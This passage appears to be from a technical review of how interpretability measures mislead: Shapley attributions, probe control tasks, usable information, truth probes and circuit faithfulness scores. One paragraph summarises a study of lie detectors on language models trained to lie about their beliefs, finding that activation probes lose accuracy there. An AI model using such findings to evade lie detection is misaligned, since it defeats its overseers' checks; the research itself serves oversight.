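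A natural reading of the positive score is that the absence of feature 1 doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only if feature 1 is absent. Marques-Silva and Huang reject explanations based on the sign because, they argue, feature 1 plays no role in producing the output of 0 or in changing it. They are right, in their sense, that it plays no role in producing the output, but their claim about changing it is less convincing. Adding feature 2 changes the output to 1 only if feature 1 stays absent. Nobody would need to change feature 1, but its value determines whether changing feature 2 has any effect.

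They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has 16 inputs, and the counts imply that this happened for about 10% of all inputs. An irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input in 1.9% of the functions, and for about 0.16% of all inputs.

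*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up by the same two researchers, looks at classifiers from other publications. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible patients, or 19.7%. In one of these cases, the patient's age and either the home area or the lack of vomiting were enough to guarantee the tree's diagnosis. The absence of petechiae, small spots under the skin, was therefore irrelevant, but it scored −0.14, while vomiting and home area each scored 0.04. For other patients, the presence of petechiae alone guarantees the same diagnosis, so counting their absence as evidence against it is hardly misleading, even if the other features already guarantee it.

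The follow-up considers the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance might measure different things. It argues that a score of 0 for a decisive feature would mislead people under any interpretation, and it quotes an influential 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of 0. This is a fair criticism of how people have promoted and used the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores violate their axioms. They can still be interpreted as an average change in the expected output, though few users may have that in mind.

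The critics' later work supports this diagnosis. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) attribute the fault to the choice of $v$ and keep Shapley's formula. Their new $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. In the four-feature example, features 2, 3 and 4 each get 1/3 and feature 1 gets 0. The old and new scores both satisfy Shapley's axioms for their own $v$, but they rank the features in opposite ways.

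The researchers compared nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the new scores, with SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring how well the top five features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, about 0.7 on a logic puzzle with six inputs and close to 0 on images of handwritten digits, where two lists of five pixels chosen from hundreds can easily have none in common. These results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that there was essentially no correlation. Disagreement also can't show which tool is better, because each is accurate by its own definition of importance.

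Users of these scores need the logical definition to find out which features were enough to fix a decision, and the usual one to find out how each feature shifted the model's output from its average. If a feature is reported only as having "an importance of zero", readers have to guess which definition was meant.

### Attributions and model behaviour

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected loan applicant asks whether a higher income would help, and an auditor asks whether a medical model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that additivity and linearity don't make attributions informative about such questions.

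In two hypothetical loan models, the score depends only on income. Both give a score of 0.2 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's income of £50,000. In model A the score rises steadily with income. In model B it peaks at £45,000 and is falling at the applicant's income. Additivity forces an attribution of $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ for both, even though a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Linearity extends this to models with more features, as long as income contributes a separate term to a sum.

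Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 0.4 concludes with probability $h$ that a raise would help. The user is right about model A with probability $h$ and right about model B with probability $1 - h$. These sum to 1, just as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. The theorem states this in general. For any behaviour near the input and any value of the attribution, some model has both, provided that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces. Any test based only on the attribution then satisfies

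$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of being right about each of two rival behaviours, in the worst case. Random guessing achieves equality.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both additive and linear, so the theorem covers both. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit, but by the theorem this inference isn't valid in general.

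The function from the numerical example shows the same conflict. At $x = 2$, the correct integrated gradient is 1, which is the number needed to divide up the rise from the baseline. The gradient is 0, which fails the additivity check but is the number needed to judge whether a small change in $x$ would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that using the gradient for this purpose gives no errors when the change is small enough. The gradient has other problems, though, since some gradient-based saliency maps barely change when researchers randomise a network's weights.

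A worst-case theorem does not settle whether attributions fail on the models that people actually train. If a user knows that a model is linear, its attributions reveal how it behaves. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that attributions can mislead on average, even for simple models. For curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ does not match the direction of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

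They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard table and image datasets. For 20 inputs per network, they changed one feature at a time and recorded whether the output went up or down and whether it moved much. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as random guessing. On simple tables, gradients and two other methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input could do better. On images, where they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten of them, no method did noticeably better than chance. Changing a single pixel rarely affects the output much, so this result may not hold for larger regions of an image.

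Their alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would raise the score, one can enter several higher incomes and look at the outputs. This takes more runs of the model than computing a gradient does, and the number grows quickly if the question involves combinations of features. The user must also decide in advance which changes matter and how large to make them, which people can skip when they use a single attribution score.

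## Probes that break information limits or do no better than controls

No equation like additivity constrains a probe's accuracy, which lies between 0 and 100% whether the probe has found something in the network or has learned the task by itself. Researchers therefore compare it with the same probe's accuracy on a control task, where the labels are random. A valid probe should score much higher on the real task, so a control score about as high as the real one is a warning sign.

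### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, an early language network that produces a list of activations for each word in a sentence. In one task, part-of-speech tagging, the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, the correct answer for "dog" was always "adverb". They drew the tags with roughly the same frequencies as in real text, so that guessing common tags would work about equally well in both tasks.

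ELMo's training gave it no reason to represent these random tags. A probe can predict them only by learning which tag goes with which word, and it can only guess for words that weren't in its training data. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
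| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

For every 1,000 words, the 1,000-unit probe gets only one more real tag right than the linear probe, but 216 more random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe this good at memorising could have scored well just by learning each word's usual tag. Low selectivity doesn't prove that it did so. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the probe's ability to memorise while barely lowering its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

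Selectivity can be negative. In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, a random choice fixed whether each vocabulary word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. No theorem requires a random task to be harder than a real one, so this output isn't impossible, but the 92.3% alone is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar.

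Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe can use it to predict the tag.

Not everyone accepts selectivity as a way to choose probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to memorise words to know a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes only from the probe, since the random tags depend on word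 identity, which is easier to read from some activations than others. Its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they mostly concern how to choose a probe. A high control score still shows that a high score on the real task isn't enough evidence on its own. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

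A control score should also be compared with its ceiling, the highest score the method could reach on the control data. *LLMs Explain't* tested whether the input embeddings of BERT, another language model, predict properties that people list for concepts, such as "has fur". On one dataset the predictions scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they still scored 0.10 when the properties were shuffled. Even with the properties themselves as input, the method could reach only 0.27 on the real properties and 0.13 on the shuffled ones. The paper overstates the result by describing the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but the shuffled scores were surprisingly close to their ceiling. When the researchers replaced only the categories, as if a dog were a kind of vehicle, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A high score therefore can't show that the embeddings encode categories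 correctly, though a small drop is less surprising when most of the properties stay the same.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on what any probe can find. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about a label $T$, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and a representation $R$ is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces that uncertainty:

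$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

The data-processing inequality states that a calculation can't add information. For any function $f$ of an input $X$,

$$I(T;f(X)) \le I(T;X).$$

A network's activations are a function of its input, so they can't contain more information about a label than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues make what they consider a mild assumption, that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so both would contain exactly the same information about parts of speech. A perfect probe with unlimited data would do equally well on BERT's activations and on the raw text, so it would reveal nothing about BERT.

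Yet real probes often do much better on a late layer than on the input. This doesn't break the inequality, because a real probe measures only the information it can use. Suppose a network receives two random bits and the label is 1 if they differ. The two bits determine the label, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But a linear probe's best probability estimate is 50% for every input, because neither bit alone gives any information about the label and the probe can't represent how they combine. If a later unit computes whether the bits differ, a linear probe on that unit can be right every time. The input and the later unit each have 1 bit of mutual information with the label, but the information a linear probe can use rises from 0 bits to 1.

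Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of probes that a researcher allows, such as all linear ones. If a probe $f$ gives the correct label $y$ a probability $f[x](y)$, its cost is $-\log_2 f[x](y)$ bits, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and certainty costs nothing. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any allowed probe can reach:

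$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

Usable information, which they call $\mathcal V$-information, is the reduction in this cost when the probe can see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but almost none that a reader can use. Decryption creates usable information without adding mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says it isn't one because no new information appears. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and doesn't apply to usable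 information.

### Information estimates below zero

Usable information can't be negative if the allowed probes include ones that ignore their input. A linear probe does this when its weights are zero, so access to $X$ can't raise the lowest possible loss. Estimates can still be negative, because researchers measure the held-out loss of the probe they trained, which may not be the best probe in the set.

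Overconfidence is a common cause. Suppose half of the labels are "yes", so a probe that ignores its input pays 1 bit per answer. Another probe is right 80% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Its average cost is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.99 - 0.2\log_2 0.01 \approx 1.34 \text{ bits},$$

and the estimate of usable information is −0.34 bits. If the same probe gave its answers a probability of 80%, the estimate would be +0.28. The negative value therefore doesn't mean that the activations lack the property. An accuracy of 80% would be impossible on balanced labels if they did.

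Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, observed the same effect on a smaller scale. They trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Over ten passes through the training data, the estimates of usable information fell to their lowest values, while accuracy on new examples declined only slightly from its peak. The models had overfitted, and they assigned lower probability to correct answers before they started giving wrong ones. An information estimate can reveal overfitting earlier than accuracy does.

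Single examples can have negative values without anything being wrong, because only the average has to be zero or above. "It is a golden hair", which the dataset labels as acceptable English, had a value of −3.25 bits, meaning the model gave this label about a tenth of the probability it would have given without seeing the sentence. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some examples with very low values had the wrong label, so these values are useful for finding labeling mistakes.

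Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments produced averages that the data-processing inequality rules out. They compared BERT's activations for a word with its fastText vector, a list of numbers that depends only on the word and not on the sentence. Under their assumption, one could recover the word from BERT's activations and then look up its fastText vector, so the activations must contain at least as much information. But the estimated gain from using BERT was negative in six of eleven languages, although in Telugu it rounded to zero. The table gives the uncertainty, in bits per word, that remained about the part of speech:

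| Language | With BERT | With fastText | Estimated gain from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Each probe's cost is the true remaining uncertainty plus an excess, because the probe isn't perfect. Write $e_B$ for the excess of the BERT probe and $e_F$ for that of the fastText probe. Then

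$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{true gain} + e_F - e_B .$$

Neither the true gain nor $e_F$ can be negative, so if noise from the finite test set is small, the Turkish result means that $e_B$ is at least 0.13 bits, over a third of the uncertainty estimated with the BERT probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of learning to recover a word from BERT's activations with limited training data, and note that they have no remedy.

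The positive gains have the same weakness. The 0.16-bit gain for English could be partly due to a poor fastText probe, and a reader couldn't tell from the number alone. Giving a probe the baseline and the activations together can reduce the problem, because the probe then doesn't have to recover the word. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops this approach, measuring the usable information that a representation adds beyond a baseline.

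In later work, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, changed the estimand so that negative values became legitimate. They measure how much a learner with limited data and possibly wrong beliefs benefits from seeing the activations. Suppose two coin tosses are unrelated, but a learner believes that they match two times out of three. Without seeing the first toss, the learner pays 1 bit to predict the second. After seeing it, the average cost is

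$$-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac23 - \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac13 \approx 1.08 \text{ bits},$$

so the first toss provides about −0.08 bits. The negative value correctly describes a learner misled by a false belief. In their experiments on grammatical relations in English, BERT's activations also had negative values when the probe had very little training data, while fastText had positive ones. The probe could easily overfit BERT's many dimensions. As with heritability, whether a negative estimate is impossible depends on which of two quantities the researcher means.

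### Self-consistency tests for mutual information

Some tools try to estimate mutual information itself. The correct value is usually unknown for images or activations, but an estimate must still follow the rules of information theory. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed three tests of this kind for estimators built on neural networks:

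- Independence: if two things are unrelated, the estimate should be zero.
- Data processing: processing the data shouldn't raise the estimate, and adding a processed copy to the original should leave it unchanged.
- Additivity: two independent pairs with the same distribution should give twice the estimate for one pair.

The tests used handwritten digits and small photographs. The independence test estimated the information between an image and its top few rows, which should be zero with no rows and should never fall as the number of rows grows. The data-processing test added a second copy of the image and a more heavily cropped copy of its top rows, which should not change the estimate. The additivity test used two unrelated images and the top rows of both.

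| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on digits | Failed |
| Generative model | Failed | Failed on photographs | Passed |

No estimator passed all three tests. CPC, MINE and SMILE (Song and Ermon's own proposal), which train a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, failed the additivity test except when only a few rows were visible. With many rows, their estimate for two images was about the same as for one.

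CPC fails partly because its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With 64 pairs in a batch, the limit is 6 bits. If one image shares 20 bits with its top rows and two images share 40 bits with theirs, CPC can return at most 6 bits in either case, so the ratio of the two estimates is near 1 instead of 2. Each estimate looks normal on its own. MINE has no such limit, but Song and Ermon prove that its variance can grow exponentially with the true information. Each additional bit roughly doubles the batch size needed to keep the noise constant.

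Later results are mixed. *MINDE* (2023) reports excellent performance on all three tests with handwritten digits. Its estimator uses diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) found that almost all the estimators it compared passed the first two tests, but none passed the additivity test. *MIST* (2025) also uses the three tests to check an estimator trained on examples.

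Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for an estimator to be accurate, since one that always returned half of the true mutual information would pass them all. The error might not matter to someone who only wants to know which layer has more information, but it would matter to someone reporting the number of bits.

### Truth probes and negation

Some probes are supposed to measure whether a language model believes a statement. If such a probe returns probabilities and the model's beliefs are coherent, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one. If the probe gives 0.9 to "cats are mammals" and 0.7 to "cats are not mammals", each value is possible on its own, but they can't both be correct because they sum to 1.6.

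Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this rule to train a probe without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and records the model's activations once with "Yes" added ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). It then looks for a probe $p$ that makes the following loss small:

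$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to one, and the second penalises a probe for returning 0.5 for both. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS remained accurate. These results suggested that the method could find correct answers in a model's activations even when its outputs are wrong.

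Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that coherence doesn't distinguish knowledge from other features. For any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can assign $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two probabilities sum to one and one of them is zero, so the probe is perfectly coherent and both terms of the loss are zero, even when $h$ has nothing to do with truth.

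The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They gave Chinchilla-70B film reviews, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Many CCS probes then identified the added word with 100% accuracy, while their accuracy on the review's sentiment fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Because CCS trains its probes to be coherent, their coherence is not evidence that they work. Rescaling attributions to sum correctly would likewise make the additivity check uninformative.

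Negation is a more informative test for probes trained on labelled statements, because their training doesn't force them to be coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2024 that truth probes fail to generalise across negation and blamed the probing methods. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues dispute that explanation. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Because the same kinds of probe worked on more capable models, Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is in the weaker models.

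This is good evidence that the model matters, but the probes could still be at fault. Bao and colleagues counted any score above chance as a success, which is a low bar. And a probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn whether the words fit together instead of whether the statement is true. "Paris is not in France" still pairs Paris with France, so this probe would give a high probability to both that statement and "Paris is in France", even if the model represented the truth of both correctly. Stronger models might make truth easier for the probe to find. Training on affirmative and negated statements together, then testing on new topics, would help separate these explanations.

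### When the model contradicts itself

A language model can also be inconsistent. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Llama-2-70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. If the model's internal probabilities for the two statements were 0.9 and 0.7, an accurate probe would return those values. A coherence check would then wrongly reject the probe because the values sum to 1.6 instead of 1.

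CCS would hide the contradiction because its final answer averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. This gives $(0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6$ for "Yes" and leaves 0.4 for "No". The two sum to one, but neither describes the model. An incoherent reading proves only that the probe is inaccurate, the model is incoherent, or both.

For further evidence, researchers can ask the model for its own probabilities. If both the model's answers and the probe's readings are self-contradictory on the same statements, the model is probably inconsistent. If only the probe's readings are, the probe is more likely at fault, though what a model says may also differ from what it represents internally.

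*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) studies stated probabilities in simulated discussions between AI agents. It replaces a claim in the prompt with its opposite and converts every probability to match, so arithmetic determines the correct answer. A control, which would also suit probes, only rewords the claim and keeps the numbers the same. If rewording shifts the answers as much as negation does, the problem may be sensitivity to wording rather than a failure of logic.

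Even a coherent probe on a coherent model may measure something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. Such a probe could easily pass the negation test, since the negation of a likely statement is usually unlikely. The paper's probes, trained on plain text, still worked in a chat format, where they ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% in Qwen 3 8B. This rules out the change of format as a source of error but doesn't show whether the probes track truth or plausibility.

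Models with known beliefs provide a more direct test. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney first verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When models lied because a prompt told them to, all four detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes became much less accurate, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the models' answers. Only the detector that read the written reasoning still did well, scoring 0.82 where chance is 0.5, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

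## Circuit scores below zero and above one

Unlike a probe, a circuit is meant to show what a network uses, not just what its activations contain. Researchers test a circuit by running it with the rest of the network disabled, then score the result. People usually interpret the score as the share of the network's performance that the circuit recovers, but it can fall below zero or above one, with values such as −1.57 and 2.15.

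### The normalised faithfulness score

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a popular test case in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model's performance is the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Sally", so the sentence no longer favours either name.

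To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt, but give every connection outside the circuit the activation it has on the corrupted prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, then normalise the circuit's performance $m$ as

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $b$ is the full model's performance on the original prompt and $b'$ its performance on the corrupted one. If $b = 4$, $b' = 0$ and $m = 3$, the score is 0.75.

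An empty circuit leaves every connection corrupted, so $m = b'$ and $F = 0$. A circuit that contains the whole network has $m = b$ and $F = 1$. On simple tasks such as IOI, most other circuits score between 0 and 1. But the formula doesn't keep $m$ between $b'$ and $b$, so a score below 0 or above 1 is possible, though it usually has a cause worth finding.

A circuit may score above one because it leaves out the part of the mechanism that works against the behaviour. Suppose some components add 7 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, so that $b = 5$, and let $b' = 0$. A circuit with only the helpful components scores $7/5 = 1.4$. To avoid favouring such circuits, Hanna and colleagues rank connections by the absolute size of their effects, even though choosing those with the most positive effects would give better-performing circuits.

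The same omission can also produce a perfect score. A circuit with helpful components worth 5 and no opposing ones has $F = 1$. Hanna and colleagues report a possible case on a task in which the model names a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. One of their fast approximate methods found a circuit that scored about 1, while circuits built from exact measurements of each connection's effect scored lower. They warn that the better-scoring circuit may be missing important components that lower performance.

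A small gap between $b$ and $b'$ can also push scores below zero or above one. If $m$ changes by 0.1, the score changes by 0.025 when the gap is 4, but by 2 when the gap is 0.05. If the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the original, the denominator is negative, so circuits that perform better get lower scores.

### Three multiple-choice questions

All of these problems appear in three examples from *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), which looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. The model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 connections, and the questions come from the marketing section of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The corrupted prompt keeps the four options but replaces the question with a generic request to choose one. Performance is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the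 three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 0.

| Question | Connections in circuit | Model, original ($b$) | Model, corrupted ($b'$) | Circuit ($m$) | Normalised score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

Recalculating the scores from these rounded performances gives slightly different values, such as 1.36 instead of 1.32 for question 2.

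On question 1, the model does worse than guessing both with and without the question, and its performance differs by only 0.12 between the two cases. The circuit's performance is just 0.14 above the model's, but dividing by such a small gap gives a score of 2.15.

The model does well on question 3 and still scores 0.53 when it can't see the question. Wu and Barez suggest that a preference for certain answer positions may explain this. The circuit does worse than the model on either prompt, so the negative score correctly indicates a bad circuit.

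Question 2 is different because the comparison itself has failed. Removing the question should take away what the model needs to answer it, but the model scores 0.17 with the question and 0.39 without it. Reading the question therefore produces no gain for the circuit to recover. The score of 1.32 makes the circuit look better than the model, but it does worse (0.09 against 0.17). A circuit that did much better than the model, at 0.39, would score 0.

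Averaging can hide all of this. The mean of the three scores is 0.63, which looks ordinary for a fairly faithful circuit. Summing the performances before dividing gives about −2.1. Nobody would report either figure for three circuits of such different sizes, but the same problem can affect an average over a whole dataset. When Wu and Barez averaged the normalised score over 152 astronomy questions, it still fluctuated widely as the circuits grew.

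### A score that can't leave the range

Wu and Barez propose a replacement, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\!\left(\left|\frac{b-m}{b-b'}\right|,\,1\right) = 1 - \min\big(|1-F|,\,1\big).$$

This score equals 1 when the circuit performs exactly as well as the model. It falls as the circuit's performance moves away from the model's, by the same amount in either direction, and it can't go below 0. For question 2, the score is $1 - |1 - 1.32| = 0.68$.

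They argue that an explanation should match the model rather than outperform it, so overshooting should count as an error. They also want to see whether larger circuits are better, which is difficult when the score jumps between −1.57 and 2.15. To test whether NDF measures something useful, they took sentences for which GPT-2, a small language model, strongly preferred a gender-stereotyped pronoun, and found ten circuits for each. For 32 sentences, they switched off the gender-related sparse autoencoder features in the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst.

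This is good evidence that matching the model's performance matters, but it doesn't test the division by $b - b'$. All ten circuits for a given sentence have the same gap, so the best circuit is the one that performs most like the model. A second comparison, between different sentences, also favoured circuits with high NDF. But Wu and Barez had chosen sentences with a strong bias, where the original and corrupted prompts are unlikely to fail as they did on question 2.

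NDF reduces instability, since no single question can dominate an average, but it also removes warnings. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both get 0, although one is 0.14 away from the model's performance and the other 1.09. If question 1 had the wider gap of question 3, its circuit would score about 0.67. On question 2, taking the absolute value discards the sign of the gap, which was the evidence that the comparison had failed. The NDF score of 0.68 looks like a decent result, whereas a normalised score of 1.32 would at least prompt someone to check the underlying numbers. Reporting $b$ and $b'$ next to the score, and counting the questions for which $b \le b'$, would keep the warning without giving up the stable average.

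Clipping also raises the expected score of a useless circuit above 0. Random circuits average about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU, because some happen to perform similarly to the model and none can score below 0 to offset them. Wu and Barez's main result is that circuits with 1.3% of the connections average about 0.6. They picked each circuit because it had the highest score of ten, which would raise any average. But the best of ten random circuits of that size scored only about 0.2 on astronomy questions, so selection alone doesn't explain the result.

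### Benchmark scores and overshoot

Whether a circuit should be penalised for outperforming the model depends on its purpose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want the components that help the model perform a task. Others want every component that affects the task, including those that hinder it. The benchmark therefore has a score for each goal. Both start from the normalised score $F(k)$ of circuits that contain a share $k$ of the network's connections:

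$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk .$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) counts as better, even when it comes from circuits that score above 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures deviation from 1 in either direction, so 0 is best. Suppose a method's circuits score 0.5 at the smaller half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 at nearly all the larger ones. Its CPR is about 1.0, the same as if every circuit had matched the model, but its CMD is about 0.5.

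Mueller and colleagues left both scores unbounded because the best and worst possible values for a real network are hard to predict, and imposing limits would lose information. They use random circuits as a reference point instead. These had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the best methods on IOI. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to half the network would score 0.75 rather than 1, because the benchmark measures no sizes between half and the whole network and draws a straight line from 0 to 1 there.

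The two scores can favour different methods. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, where a perfect total is 12. Someone who looked only at CPR would have chosen the method whose circuits behaved much less like the models. The paper's preferred summary caps $F$ at 1, so it ignores overshoot, but the paper also reports both benchmark scores.

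### Backup components

Building a circuit from the components with the largest individual effects can go wrong when components compensate for each other. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), attention heads called name movers promote the correct name, and when researchers disable these heads, backup name movers promote it instead.

Suppose a primary component adds 3 to performance, and a backup adds 2 but only when the primary is off. With both available, performance is 3. Disabling the primary lowers it to 2, an effect of 1. Disabling the backup changes nothing. Disabling both lowers performance to 0, an effect of 3. The individual effects add up to 1, a third of the joint effect. Individual effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. If the model needs both of two components to reach a performance of 3, disabling either one has an effect of 3, and the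 individual effects add up to 6.

Individual effects don't have to sum to the joint effect, so neither mismatch is a measurement error. Shapley's formula would assign effects that do sum to it, 2 for the primary and 1 for the backup, but calculating them exactly requires measuring performance for every possible subset of components. That isn't feasible for a network with hundreds of attention heads.

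Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-2. Replacing the name movers' activations with those from another prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while doing the same to the backups lowered it by 0.74. Ranking components by these numbers would put the backups first and might leave the name movers out of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held components further downstream at their original values to stop them from compensating. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16, and the backups' fell to 0.60.

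Both pairs of numbers can be correct because they measure different things. The 0.14 reflects what happens when the name movers fail and the rest of the network can respond. The 1.16 is closer to what the name movers contribute while the network is working normally. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know about the backups, since disabling the primary components may barely affect it.

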